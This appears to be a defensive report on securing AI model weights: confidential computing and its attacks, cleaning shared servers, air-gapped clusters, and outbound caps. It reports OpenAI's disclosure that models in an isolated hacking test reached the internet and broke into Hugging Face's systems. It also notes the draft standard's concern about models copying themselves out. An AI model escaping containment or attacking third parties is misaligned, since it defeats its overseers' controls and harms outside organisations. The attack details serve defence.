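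Each of B's sixteen GPUs holds about 63 GB of the 1 TB model, and transferring that share at 4 GB per second takes about 16 seconds. If all eight GPUs in a server had to share that rate, loading would take about two minutes. Either delay is small for a model that stays in service for weeks, but it matters more for a service that frequently swaps models.

Once the model is loaded, only questions, answers and instructions need to cross the connection. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical questions to language models, and almost none for the largest model tested. Zhu and colleagues work for Phala, which sells confidential computing. They used a single GPU, so their result doesn't include the slowdown from protecting traffic between B's sixteen GPUs and two servers, and that slowdown could be larger.

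### Attacks on the memory bus

Step 5 depends on the processor's TEE, because the VM holds both the key and the plaintext weights before it sends them to the GPU. If that TEE fails, an attacker can take the whole model without attacking the GPU.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) demonstrated such a failure in *TEE.fail*. They placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 main memory and recorded the traffic, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The processor encrypted this traffic, but writing the same data to the same address always produced the same encrypted version. By comparing repeated patterns, they recovered secrets, including the keys that sign attestation reports.

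With a stolen signing key, an attacker can forge a report for a VM that has no protection. The researchers also showed that this could undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation, so a customer might believe its model was running in confidential mode when it was not. In B's case, every check in step 3 could pass, and B's service would send its key to the attacker.

The attack requires physical access to a server and control of its system software. An outside intruder seldom has both, but the provider does, and so might a technician who works with one of its administrators. Two other 2025 attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, targeted servers with older DDR4 memory. The device used in Battering RAM cost about $50.

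Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. The weakness lies in how the hardware encrypts memory, so a software update would not be enough to fix it.

B can reduce the risk by having its key service accept only processors that an independent auditor has recorded at a guarded site. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would then be useless. This does not help if someone tampers with one of the recorded servers, so B also needs to know who can open the racks and whether cameras or seals would reveal tampering. Confidential computing therefore protects strongly against a provider's remote administrators, but much less against a provider that sets out to steal the model.

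### What the SL5 draft requires of accelerators

The draft SL5 standard does not accept that exclusion. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators, the general term for GPUs and similar chips, to protect weights even if an attacker controls the server, taps its connections or physically attacks the chip. These requirements apply inside weight enclaves, the subnetworks for systems that need direct access to the weights:

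- **Identity and keys.** Each accelerator has an identity key built in at the factory and a secure store for other keys that the server cannot read.
- **Control of its own memory.** The accelerator decides whether the server may read its memory, and even an administrator cannot override it. It has to block the server before it decrypts incoming data, and finish encrypting outgoing data before it allows access again.
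- **Encrypted links.** The hardware encrypts everything that passes between accelerators, including over NVLink.
- **Tamper protection.** The chip detects physical interference wherever it holds plaintext data, and may respond by erasing that data.
- **Approved code only.** The accelerator checks a signature on all the code it runs, from its firmware to the small programs that make up a calculation.

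According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs fall short because they depend on the processor's TEE to isolate their memory and verify code. A successful attack on that TEE, such as TEE.fail, could therefore undermine the GPU's protection too. The draft's account of current products relies on NVIDIA documents from 2023 and 2025, so newer chips may have partly fixed this weakness.

Checking signatures is not enough either. A language model runs as a long series of small programs, and the server determines which one the GPU runs next. An attacker who controls the server could run signed programs in an order that copies the weights into an outgoing answer. Thiergart and colleagues say current products have no defence against this.

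They suggest two approaches. The accelerator's firmware could accept programs only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the server's main processor. Alternatively, the developer could merge many small programs into a few large ones and verify in advance that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. The second approach needs no help from the chip maker, but it creates more work for the developer, who would have to repeat the verification whenever the code changed.

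The other requirements need new hardware, which takes years to design. The draft aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and it urges developers to press chip makers now, while there is still time to influence the designs. It lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

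## Clearing a server before the next tenant

When tenant A gives up a bare metal server, the provider rents it to another tenant, B. The server may still hold A's data, such as pieces of a model on a local drive. A may also have altered the server's software so that it copies B's weights once B loads them.

Reinstalling the operating system solves only a small part of this problem because it rewrites only the boot drive. The main board, GPUs, network cards and drives each have firmware, built-in software stored in their own memory chips. The BMC and the DPU also have their own operating systems and storage. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) pointed out that even replacing the disks leaves the BMC's storage untouched.

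### The procedure in order

NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes how the company's NICo software prepares bare metal servers for reuse. The procedure below covers most of the same steps, but also reinstalls the DPU and requires stricter evidence.

| Step | What it removes | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Revoke credentials | The old tenant's access, and the value of any password left on the server | A login with each old credential fails |
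| 2. Detach networks | Paths to the old tenant's machines and storage | The switches no longer list the server's old routes and partitions |
| 3. Erase disks by destroying their keys | Data on local drives | Each drive reports success, and a test pattern written beforehand is gone |
| 4. Reset GPUs and clear memory | Data in GPU memory and main memory | A log of the resets; a test program finds no old data |
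| 5. Reinstall the DPU's software | Changes to the card's operating system, firmware and filtering rules | Fingerprints of the installed software match the provider's own copies |
| 6. Verify or rewrite firmware | Altered or outdated firmware | A fingerprint taken by hardware other than the device under test |
| 7. Measure the boot process | Nothing, but it can reveal what the earlier steps missed | Signed measurements match the expected values |
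| 8. Attach the next tenant | The server's quarantine | The server reaches only the new tenant's networks |

Removing A's credentials and network access comes first so that a program A left behind cannot send data out or receive instructions during the cleaning. NICo also restarts the server into a small temporary operating system and cleans from there, so that nothing on A's disks is running. It takes its boot measurements before it erases the disks. A provider that rewrites firmware afterwards should measure again, because the first measurement does not cover later changes.

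The credentials include accounts on the BMC and any that the control plane issued to the server. Without waiting for the provider, a departing tenant can tell its key service to stop giving that server the key to the weights.

To detach the Ethernet network, NICo removes the tenant's settings from the DPU and moves the server to an administrative network. NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* explains that NICo reports the release as complete only after the DPU confirms that it has left every tenant network. But a DPU that A has taken over could send a false confirmation, so the provider should check the switches too.

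### Erasing disks and memory

Overwriting a 30 TB drive at 5 GB per second takes 100 minutes and may miss spare areas that the operating system cannot access. Cryptographic erasure is faster. The drive encrypts everything it stores with an internal key, and on command it destroys that key and creates a new one. The old data remains on the drive, but nobody can decrypt it.

NICo uses this method on NVMe drives, the fast flash drives in most GPU servers, and keeps the server out of service if the erasure fails. Drives behind a separate storage controller can need their own erasure routine, and NICo has routines for some Dell and Lenovo models. A tenant can also protect itself by encrypting its local files with a key it never stores on the server.

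Main memory is harder to check. A restart does not reliably clear it, so NICo relies on a setting that tells the firmware to overwrite the memory the next time the server starts. The NICo check passes if this setting is on, which shows that the firmware will be asked to overwrite the memory, but not that it has done so. Some sites also cut the server's mains power so that the memory loses its contents.

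NICo's cleanup report has entries for drives, main memory and InfiniBand, but none for GPU memory. The provider therefore needs its own record that it reset each GPU, though a reset does not rewrite the GPU's firmware. The provider should also run a test program that looks for old data, including in local memory, which *LeftoverLocals* showed that some GPUs did not clear.

The trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and boot measurements, may still hold the previous tenant's keys. NICo can clear the TPM remotely only on servers whose management interface supports this.

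### The DPU and its trust in the server

The provider relies on the DPU to keep tenant A inside its own virtual network. In the default mode, the card's Arm processor controls the traffic, but the server's administrator, here tenant A, can update the card's firmware and change its mode, according to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*.

A can get into the DPU through RShim, a private link inside the server between the main processor and the DPU. Nanos and colleagues note that NVIDIA's own instructions for this mode involve using RShim to restart the DPU's processor and install a complete new operating system on it.

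Any changes A made to the network card would remain after the server's operating system was reinstalled. B would then receive a server whose network card A controlled, and any weights sent to the server unencrypted would pass through that card.

Zero-trust mode is meant to prevent this. It can place five restrictions on the server:

- It blocks RShim.
- It restricts the server from writing firmware to the card.
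- It stops the server from making itself the owner of the card's network ports.
- It hides the card's hardware counters.
- It blocks a tracing function used for debugging.

The provider turns the mode on from the DPU's own processor, and from then on manages the DPU through that processor or the DPU's own BMC. According to NVIDIA, the DPU appears to the server as only an ordinary network card.

The provider can choose the restrictions individually, so a customer should ask whether RShim is blocked. According to *mlxprivhost*, NVIDIA's guide to the tool that sets the mode, the other restrictions apply immediately, but blocking RShim requires a power cycle. Without one, the link stays open even though the settings look correct.

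A tenant can check this from its own operating system by looking for the RShim device and its virtual network connection. Nanos and colleagues say that neither should exist on a properly configured shared cluster. The device appears through a driver, so a tenant that finds nothing should confirm that the driver is installed before trusting the result.

When they ran this check at a handful of providers in 2026, they found at least one misconfigured host with the RShim path present. They do not report using it to alter the card. The mistake does occur on rented servers, but the sample is too small to estimate how often.

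Blocking RShim for the next tenant does not undo changes the previous tenant made. NICo installs the DPU's operating system when a server first joins the cluster, but NVIDIA does not list reinstalling it among the steps between tenants. Skipping this step is safe only if the restrictions held throughout the previous tenant's rental. Nanos and colleagues advise providers to reinstall the DPU's operating system and rewrite its firmware between tenants.

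NVIDIA's *Bare-metal Reprovisioning* describes how to do this on BlueField-3 cards. The card's BMC stores "golden images", known good copies of the software that starts the card and of its network firmware:

1. The server's root of trust, a component that protects its startup, sends the command. The DPU and the management network cannot send it.
2. The BMC writes the golden images to the card.
3. The card starts from them and installs its normal operating system from a server on the network.
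4. A final reset activates the new network firmware.

The default time limits are 15 minutes for the golden images and 60 minutes for the network installation. The BMC waits for three log messages, one each for a completed firmware update, a finished installation and a running Linux system. Software on the card can write to the same log, so these three messages are weak evidence if the card was compromised. The provider should also compare the fingerprints of the golden images with its own records, because reinstalling from an altered copy would restore the alteration.

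### The BMC firmware that survived a handover

In 2018 the firmware security company Eclypsium tested whether a change to a BMC would survive a handover. Its researchers rented a bare metal server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud and recorded its serial number. They harmlessly changed one bit in a comment in the BMC's firmware and added an administrator account to the BMC. Then they returned the server and rented machines under another account until they got the same one back.

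IBM's cleaning had removed the extra account but left the altered firmware and the BMC's logs and root password in place. The new customer could have learned about the previous customer's activity from the logs, and the previous customer might have been able to use the password again.

Eclypsium called the weakness Cloudborne and published it in February 2019. It existed because software on the server can send commands to the BMC over internal channels that require no password. Some BMCs did not check the signature on new firmware before installing it, and others had flaws that let an attacker bypass the check.

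IBM updated the firmware and rated the problem as low severity, according to SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component*. Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10 because a BMC can read the server's memory and send data to an outside network. Eclypsium's rating is more relevant to a tenant with plaintext weights in memory. The test used a harmless change on one provider's hardware, so it showed that altered firmware could persist but did not demonstrate theft.

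Six years later, Eclypsium found a way to take over a BMC without a password. *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* describes the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, which is in AMI's MegaRAC BMC software. MegaRAC can accept requests without a password from the server that the BMC manages, but it identified those requests by information that the sender could forge.

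The flaw could let an attacker create an administrator account and alter firmware. The attacker could send requests over the management network or from inside the server, where a bare metal tenant already has administrator rights. Eclypsium gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and warned that more than a dozen manufacturers use AMI's software. It found the flaw after AMI fixed a similar one from 2023.

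When Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025, it knew of no attacks. On 25 June, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have used, and US federal agencies had until 16 July to repair it. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives both dates. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that this was the first BMC flaw on the list.

AMI released a patch, but each manufacturer had to include it in its own update. Installing that update takes the server out of use, so the gap between tenants is a good time to do it. The update fixes the vulnerability but does not necessarily remove an account or altered firmware that an attacker has already left behind.

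### Checking firmware and measuring the boot

A provider that checked only whether the BMC reported the current version number would probably have missed Eclypsium's change, because the researchers altered one bit in the latest official version. Moore gives a worse example, an implant called iLOBleed, found on HPE servers in 2021. When an administrator tried to upgrade the BMC, iLOBleed faked the upgrade and stayed in place.

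Rewriting the firmware through the BMC is therefore not always reliable either. Stronger evidence comes from a separate security chip that checks the BMC's storage before the BMC starts, or from equipment that reads the storage directly. NVIDIA does not include a full rewrite in its normal cleanup and leaves it to sites whose policy requires one.

It is easier to stop a tenant from altering the BMC in the first place. Before each rental, NICo disables communication from the server to its BMC and locks the server's startup settings. Moore also recommends closing this channel. Given Cloudborne, a provider should also change the BMC's password at every handover.

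After cleaning the server, the provider uses boot measurements to check that the cleaning worked. Secure boot allows only signed software to start, but it cannot detect malicious software signed with a stolen key. As each piece of software starts, measured boot records its fingerprint in the TPM, and the provider uses attestation to compare the fingerprints with the expected values. The BMC and DPU need their own checks.

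NICo's attestation is off by default. It can also run in a permissive mode, in which the site's policy determines how the results are treated. A customer should ask whether a wrong measurement keeps a server out of use.

### The cost of an idle server

The cost of cleaning depends on how often the server changes hands. As an invented example, suppose the full procedure takes three hours:

| Length of each rental | Share of time lost to cleaning |
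|---|---|
| One day | 11% |
| One month | 0.4% |
| One year | 0.03% |

For a laboratory that rents servers for a year, the cost is too small to justify skipping a step. A provider that rents by the hour or the day has a much stronger reason to save time, and might skip the DPU reinstallation or accept a firmware version number as proof. It can reduce the loss by automating the work and, where possible, returning servers to the same tenant, which may not require the full procedure.

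Rushing to hand over a server also leads to mistakes, such as the missing InfiniBand key described earlier. Incomplete cleaning is even harder to notice, because the server works normally and the next tenant bears most of the risk.

NVIDIA's checklist for returning a server to service allows "an approved exception" when disk cleanup has not succeeded. For manual procedures, NVIDIA tells operators to record the machine, the work done, the reason, the person responsible and the evidence. B should ask for a similar record of every step for each server it receives, including any exceptions. New servers need checking too, since they almost always arrive with old firmware, according to Eclypsium.

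## Building and running an air-gapped cluster

Separating tenants does not keep out an intruder who comes from the internet through a service that tenant B itself has opened. If B moves its 1 TB model to its own cluster and fully disconnects that cluster from outside networks, the intruder has no route in. People use "air-gapped" loosely, so anyone offered such a cluster should ask how data gets in and out.

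### Three arrangements that people call air-gapped

A true air gap rules out even an encrypted tunnel to an outside network, so data crosses only when a person carries it in or out, usually on a drive.

A data diode passes data in only one direction. It is usually an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving side has no light source on that fibre, so no software fault or wrong setting can make it send anything back. Ordinary network connections rely on replies to confirm that data has arrived, so a diode needs special software on both sides. The sender gets no confirmation over the link, so it repeats each file or adds error-correcting data.

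If the diode points into the cluster, B can bring in software and training data, and no weights can leave through it. If it points out, B can export logs and no outsider can send commands through it, but a program inside the cluster could send the weights out. At 10 gigabits per second, 1 TB would take about 13 minutes. A service that answers questions from outside needs traffic in both directions. Two diodes, one each way, amount to a two-way connection, so its safety depends on the systems that check the traffic.

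The loosest arrangement is a private network with a guarded gateway, such as a firewall or a proxy that inspects each message. The software company VIDIZMO points out that such a network still has a physical route to the outside, so someone can permit a licence check or a model download by adding a rule. An air-gapped network has no such route, so a rule change cannot open a connection. High-assurance guards are stronger gateways, but ordinary commercial products generally lack their capabilities, according to NIST guidance reproduced in the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

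| Arrangement | Claim it can support | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | Nobody can enter the cluster or take data from it over a network | Someone carries malware in or weights out |
| Diode into the cluster | Nothing leaves over this link | Harmful files come in |
| Diode out of the cluster | Nobody can send commands over this link | The weights leave over it |
| Private network with a gateway | Only permitted traffic passes, as long as the gateway works as intended | A flaw or a wrong rule opens a path in either direction |

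A gateway is easy to overlook. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models undergoing a hacking test in a "highly isolated environment" had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The environment's only permitted connection was to an internal service that supplied software packages, which made that service part of the boundary.

A customer can check a claim of "no connection" by asking for a list of every cable and radio link that leaves the room. The list should include the management network and the equipment that controls power and cooling, because the makers of such equipment sometimes connect to it remotely.

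### The disconnected network in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their standard, a preliminary draft, in March 2026. It covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and new chips. The aim is for a developer who has taken these measures to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft is written as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and leaves most of the ordinary controls to later versions.

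The draft is written for a laboratory whose models do much of its research. Such a laboratory earns more by using its most valuable models internally than by serving customers with them, which makes it practical to disconnect them. The draft's SL5 Network supports training, research and internal use, and the public cannot reach any part of it. A company like B, which sells its model's answers over the internet, would have to run that model somewhere else, with weaker isolation.

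The weight enclaves lie inside the SL5 Network. The rules about code differ from one part of the network to another:

| Part of the network | What runs there | Which code may run |
|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Training, fine-tuning, answering questions, research that examines the weights | Only tested and signed code |
| Rest of the SL5 Network | Researchers' other work; lower-risk models | Approved software, though the developer may balance this rule against speed |
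| Confined environments outside the enclaves | Experiments that AI models write and run | Code without full human review, with few privileges |

A researcher who wants to fine-tune a model writes the code outside the enclave, because the draft bans interactive programming inside. The code is then tested and signed before the enclave runs it. This slows down researchers who are used to changing a line and rerunning the code, which is one reason the draft keeps as much work as possible out of the enclaves.

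The enclaves are not strictly air-gapped, though Thiergart and colleagues also use that term for them. Code goes in and answers come out through a controlled interface that limits how much data can leave. An enclave is closer to a private network with a gateway, inside a larger network that has no outside connection. An intruder from the internet would have to cross both boundaries.

The confined environments need particular care because they run code written by AI models, as OpenAI's test environment did. Any service they share with an enclave is therefore part of the enclave's boundary. The draft lists models that try to copy themselves out as a threat, but leaves specific measures against them to later revisions.

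### Connecting several sites

The SL5 Network may cover several sites, including distant offices. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryptors in series, made by different suppliers, so if one supplier's firmware or key handling has a flaw, an eavesdropper still has to defeat the other supplier's device. The two count as separate boundaries only if no single administrator controls the keys of both.

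Each encryptor must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. Government contractors can get devices that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, has certified to a higher standard. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether Level 3 is enough against the attackers they consider.

Using two devices also makes the link less reliable, because it stops when either one fails. If each were out of service for nine hours a year at different times, the link would be down for eighteen. An operator under pressure might run a cable around the broken device, which would remove half the protection. A spare link therefore needs its own pair of encryptors, and the draft lists the design of such spares as an open question.

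The enclaves have stricter rules. Each must fit inside one facility, and two enclaves may not connect directly over a network. If a transfer is too large for an enclave's outbound limit, people must carry it on encrypted drives. Enclave traffic that leaves the secured rooms must run through hardened conduits with alarms, even if encrypted. The usual American rules for secret facilities require such conduits only for unencrypted traffic.

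### The cost to training across sites

These rules may make it impossible to train one model at several sites. In ordinary distributed training, the GPUs combine their changes to the weights after every step, and the combined changes can be as large as the model itself.

Suppose B trains its 1 TB model at two sites and each step takes ten seconds. The sites would normally exchange updates after every step, or 8,640 times a day. If a courier can carry the updates only once a day, each site takes 8,640 steps alone between exchanges. The two copies of the model diverge, and merging them may lose much of what each has learned.

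Larger drives would not help, because the problem is delay. A courier who carries 100 TB between the sites in four hours averages about 56 gigabits per second, faster than many network links, but the updates still arrive four hours late.

Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning with a daily exchange on physical media could get around this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the scores. Each site's copy of the model could make attempts all day, and each night the sites could combine what their copies had learned, though by evening the copies would be working from day-old weights. The draft reports no test of whether a leading model trained this way would be as good.

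Another question in the draft is whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryptors in series. If so, there would be a case for relaxing the rule on drives. If not, a developer might have to train each model at a single site, and the power available there would limit the model's size.

### Rooms, shielding and approval

All equipment on the SL5 Network, including the researchers' terminals, has to stand in "Red Zones". These rooms follow parts of ICD 705, the American directive for rooms in which intelligence agencies handle secrets:

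- Walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell that also muffles sound. There are no windows unless safety rules require them.
- Everyone enters through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person.
- Shielding blocks radio signals, and filtered power lines keep an eavesdropper from learning about the equipment through its power use.
- The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones.
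- Alarms cover every entrance and the space inside. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if secret material lies open in the room, or 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers.

The enclave's servers also go into shielded racks. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how strong this shielding should be, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Both decisions affect the cost, because every cable and cooling pipe that enters a shielded space needs special treatment. Thiergart and colleagues also ask how far sites should avoid sharing power, cooling and fire suppression.

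Another open question is who approves the result. A government agency normally accredits a room for intelligence work, but the draft assigns this to the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager. Their approval is only the company's own claim until someone independent has inspected the site.

The essay for IFP proposes starting with small government pilot facilities that run finished models without pretraining new ones. This avoids the problem of training across sites. The pilots could also take in a model whose importance becomes clear only after training. The essay estimates that full-scale, government-owned facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

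### Bringing in software

Once the cluster has no connection, even a routine update becomes a small project. Suppose B needs the latest repair for NVIDIA's Container Toolkit:

1. **Fetch.** On a computer outside the cluster, an employee downloads the update and every package it depends on, and checks the makers' signatures.
2. **Screen.** The files go to a staging area, which is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated scanners examine them there.
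3. **Review.** If a scanner flags a file or cannot process it, the file stays in quarantine until a person decides.
4. **Test.** Engineers install the update on a few spare servers set up like those in the cluster.
5. **Sign.** Two people approve the update and sign it with the company's own key.
6. **Carry in.** A new drive or an inward diode takes the signed files to a package store inside the cluster, which checks the signature again.
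7. **Install.** The servers take the update from that store, a few at a time, so that a faulty one does not stop the whole cluster.

The staging area, the screening and the review of flagged files come from the SL5 draft, which also requires code in the enclaves to be tested and signed. The other steps are one sensible way to complete the procedure.

The internal package store should hold only packages that people have brought in. If it can fetch a missing package from the internet on request, it is a gateway, and the cluster is no longer air-gapped.

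Other software relies on outside services too. The cluster needs its own time source and its own system for issuing certificates, or encrypted connections will start to fail. Programs that contact their maker to check a licence need an offline licence. If B uses confidential computing, it also needs a local service to verify attestation reports, and somebody has to bring in chip makers' lists of revoked keys. B should find all these dependencies before it disconnects the cluster, since each one it misses will put pressure on staff to reconnect the cluster temporarily.

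### Bringing in data

Training data is harder to screen than software, because there is far more of it and it has no maker's signature. An attacker might plant text on public websites so that a model trained on it later misbehaves. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to screen everything a model might take in, including images, sound, code and configuration files, with stricter thresholds for riskier data.

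Human review does not scale well. Suppose B brings in a billion documents and the scanner flags one in 10,000. Reviewing those 100,000 documents at two minutes each would take one person nearly two years of full-time work. The draft allows a developer to review only a sample of the quarantined data, as long as the sample is large enough to show how well the scanner works.

The bigger weakness is that, under the draft's detailed rules, people review only quarantined files, so an attack the scanner misses enters the cluster unreviewed. The draft says the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. It recommends that developers fund research and record which version of the scanner checked which data, so they can rescan it when the tools improve. Staging therefore gives B good control over when and how data enters, but much less assurance that the data is harmless.

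### Getting results and logs out

Any data that leaves the cluster could contain weights, so the simplest way to handle logs is to keep them inside the cluster and have the security staff work there. This costs more because the staff need secured rooms and cannot easily use an outside monitoring company.

If some logs have to leave the cluster, B should export them in a fixed, simple format that a reviewer can read. Compressed or encrypted files are a poor choice because a reviewer can't easily tell whether they contain log entries or pieces of a model. If B exported 10 GB of such files every day without checking them, a program inside the cluster could send out the whole 1 TB model in 100 days.

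Research results need similar checks. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's answers among the assets to protect, because a rival could use them to train a similar model. A short report that two people have read is much easier to approve than a folder of raw output. The approved route should also be quick enough to use every day, so that people don't skip it when they are in a hurry.

### Repairs

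A manufacturer cannot log in to a disconnected cluster to find a fault, so its technician has to visit. Under the draft, someone with the highest internal clearance must accompany the technician throughout, two authorised people must be in the room, and the company must log everything the technician does. The technician's own laptop and phone have to stay outside. B therefore needs its own diagnostic computers inside the cluster, with software that has gone through staging.

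A large operator can manage the work of escorting repair staff. As an invented example, suppose a cluster needs ten repairs a week and each takes two hours. With two escorts at each repair, escorting would take 40 staff hours a week, about one full-time job. A small company may find it harder to keep enough cleared people available at night and during holidays.

Parts can carry data out or malware in. B should destroy failed drives, as well as BMCs and network cards whose storage it cannot reliably erase, instead of returning them under warranty. The draft calls for physical inspection of critical new parts before first use and at intervals afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. A company that keeps spare parts on site can inspect them in advance, so inspection doesn't delay repairs.

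### Patching late

An air-gapped cluster is usually behind on updates. If updates are brought in once a month, a fix arrives about two weeks after its release on average, and a week of testing extends the delay to three. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, who leads a research team at the security company ESET, warned that an air gap does not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems (ESET, 2021).

The delay is more dangerous when an attacker can reach the flaw without a network connection. The computers that read drives and open incoming files should get updates first, since a hostile file reaches them before any others. The scanners in the staging area are outside the gap, so B can update them every day.

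The software that confines code from outsiders or from AI models comes next. An attacker could exploit the 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit, for example, even on a disconnected server. Flaws that attackers can exploit only over the internet can wait for the monthly delivery. B also needs a faster procedure for emergencies, with the same checks and people on call to carry them out, or someone will eventually plug in an unchecked drive.

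### How attackers have crossed air gaps

In 2021 ESET compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware built for air-gapped networks, which had appeared over 15 years. All 17 were used for some form of espionage, and all used USB drives to move data in and out. Four of them had come to light in the first half of 2020.

The study included only malware that set up a hidden offline channel between the attacker and the isolated network, according to SecurityWeek, so it does not show that USB drives are the only way across. It would not include an employee who walked out with a copy or an attack that nobody discovered. SecurityWeek also notes that all 17 tools targeted Windows. GPU servers normally run Linux, so the tools would not have worked on them directly, but they might have worked on the office computers where staff prepare files for transfer.

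ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a later case of such a channel, in which an espionage group attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019. The malware travelled on a USB drive that staff used on both connected and isolated computers. A user on an isolated computer opened a program disguised as a folder, and the program saved details of the computer to the drive. When the drive returned to a connected computer, the attackers received the details and put new programs on the drive. The isolated computer ran those programs the next time someone plugged the drive in.

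The group later used a second, more flexible toolset against a government organisation in an EU country several times between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET considers it unusual for one group to deploy two such toolsets in five years. The method is still in use. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean group's campaign, which the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* adds that five of the campaign's six tools were new, and that the group used removable media to pass commands and information to and from isolated systems.

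These channels needed the same drive to go back and forth. B can break them by using each drive in one direction only. A drive that has entered the cluster never leaves, and a separate, empty drive carries approved results out. ESET also recommends the following:

- Remove or disable USB ports on every machine that does not need them.
- Clean each drive before anyone plugs it into an isolated system.
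- Stop computers from running programs stored on removable drives.
- Keep e-mail away from the connected computers, for example by opening it in a separate virtual machine.
- Examine the isolated systems regularly for malware.

The size of the weights gives B some further protection. Stolen documents take up little space, but a 1 TB model would fill a 1 TB drive. If attackers could hide 50 GB on each drive that left the cluster, they would need 20 trips to remove the whole model. B may notice the extra data if it records how full each drive is on leaving.

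Suppliers are another way across the gap, because every server and software update comes from outside it. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and became public in 2010, could spread on USB drives and probably reached the plant through contractors. An altered chip or baseboard management controller (BMC) could enter an AI cluster inside a new server. The air gap makes such an implant less useful for stealing weights, because the implant has no outside network connection to send them over. It could still damage the model or copy weights to a drive that someone connects later.

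### Signals that leak from the equipment

Electronic equipment gives off weak radio waves, and its power use changes with the work it does. A nearby eavesdropper may be able to infer some of the data from these emanations, and malware inside the cluster could vary them on purpose to send a message. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists both leaked emanations and digital access to air-gapped networks among the ways to attack an AI developer.

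For the weights themselves, such a channel is probably too slow. The table assumes that an eavesdropper receives 1,000 bits per second without error. That rate is an example, not a measurement:

| What leaks | Size in bits | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 | About a quarter of a second |
| A page of research notes | 24,000 | 24 seconds |
| B's 20 GB model | 160 billion | About 5 years |
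| B's 1 TB model | 8 trillion | About 250 years |

Even if the channel were a thousand times faster, sending the 1 TB model would take three months. All 17 sets of malware in the 2021 study used USB drives, which suggests that spies have found drives more practical. A radio channel would leave fewer traces, though, so the absence of known radio cases is weaker evidence than it seems.

Shielding is therefore worth its cost mainly for protecting keys, passwords and research ideas. The SL5 draft requires shielded racks for the enclave servers that process the weights, but by this arithmetic the equipment that creates and stores keys needs shielding at least as much.

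A stolen key is useful only to someone who also has the encrypted files, and the drives that travel between enclaves are an obvious place to get them. A thief who picked up the key in a quarter of a second and later stole one drive from a courier could have the whole model. B should therefore use a new key for each drive, send it by a different route only after the drive has arrived, and destroy the key as soon as the receiving site has loaded the weights.

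## Limiting how much data can leave

Tenant B sells its model's answers over the internet, so it cannot air-gap the servers that produce them, but it can limit how much data they send out. The weights take up 1 TB, while a 500-token answer takes up about 1 kilobyte. Over a 100-gigabit link with no limit, an intruder could send out the whole model in 80 seconds. If the cluster's hardware lets out no more than 100 GB a day, the same theft would take ten days, even if the intruder controls every server inside.

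An outbound cap is an enforced limit on how much data can leave a system in a given time. It slows a thief down no matter how they got in, which gives the defender time to notice the theft and stop it.

### From a blog post to a draft standard

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt, set out the idea in detail, though he expected that others already knew the basic proposal. He compared the amount of text a model generates over its lifetime with the size of its weights. A common rule for efficient training is to use about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (each number in the weights). If the model then generates far more text than it was trained on, the developer should probably have spent more on training. Greenblatt therefore expected the total output of a developer's best model to be at most ten to a hundred times its training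 text, and perhaps much less.

At two bytes per parameter, B's model has 500 billion parameters and needs about 10 trillion tokens of training text. If it also generates 10 trillion tokens over its life, that output takes up about 21 TB uncompressed. In Greenblatt's most optimistic case, compressing each token to a tenth of a bit shrinks the output to 125 GB. B could then set a lifetime limit smaller than the weights, so that the full model could never leave over the network.

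Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that such a scheme could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that limiting uploads and compressing answers would be a useful defence even without that guarantee. He wrote that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

A year later, Anthropic was using the idea. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold its weights, and calls them more experimental than the company's other new measures. To set them up, the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect intrusions. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would have great difficulty extracting the weights before being noticed. It also saw the controls as preparation for air-gapped networks, in case those became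 necessary.

Anthropic gave no figure for the limit. It designed these protections to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not states that specifically target the company. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic still enforced the limit in the network in early 2026.

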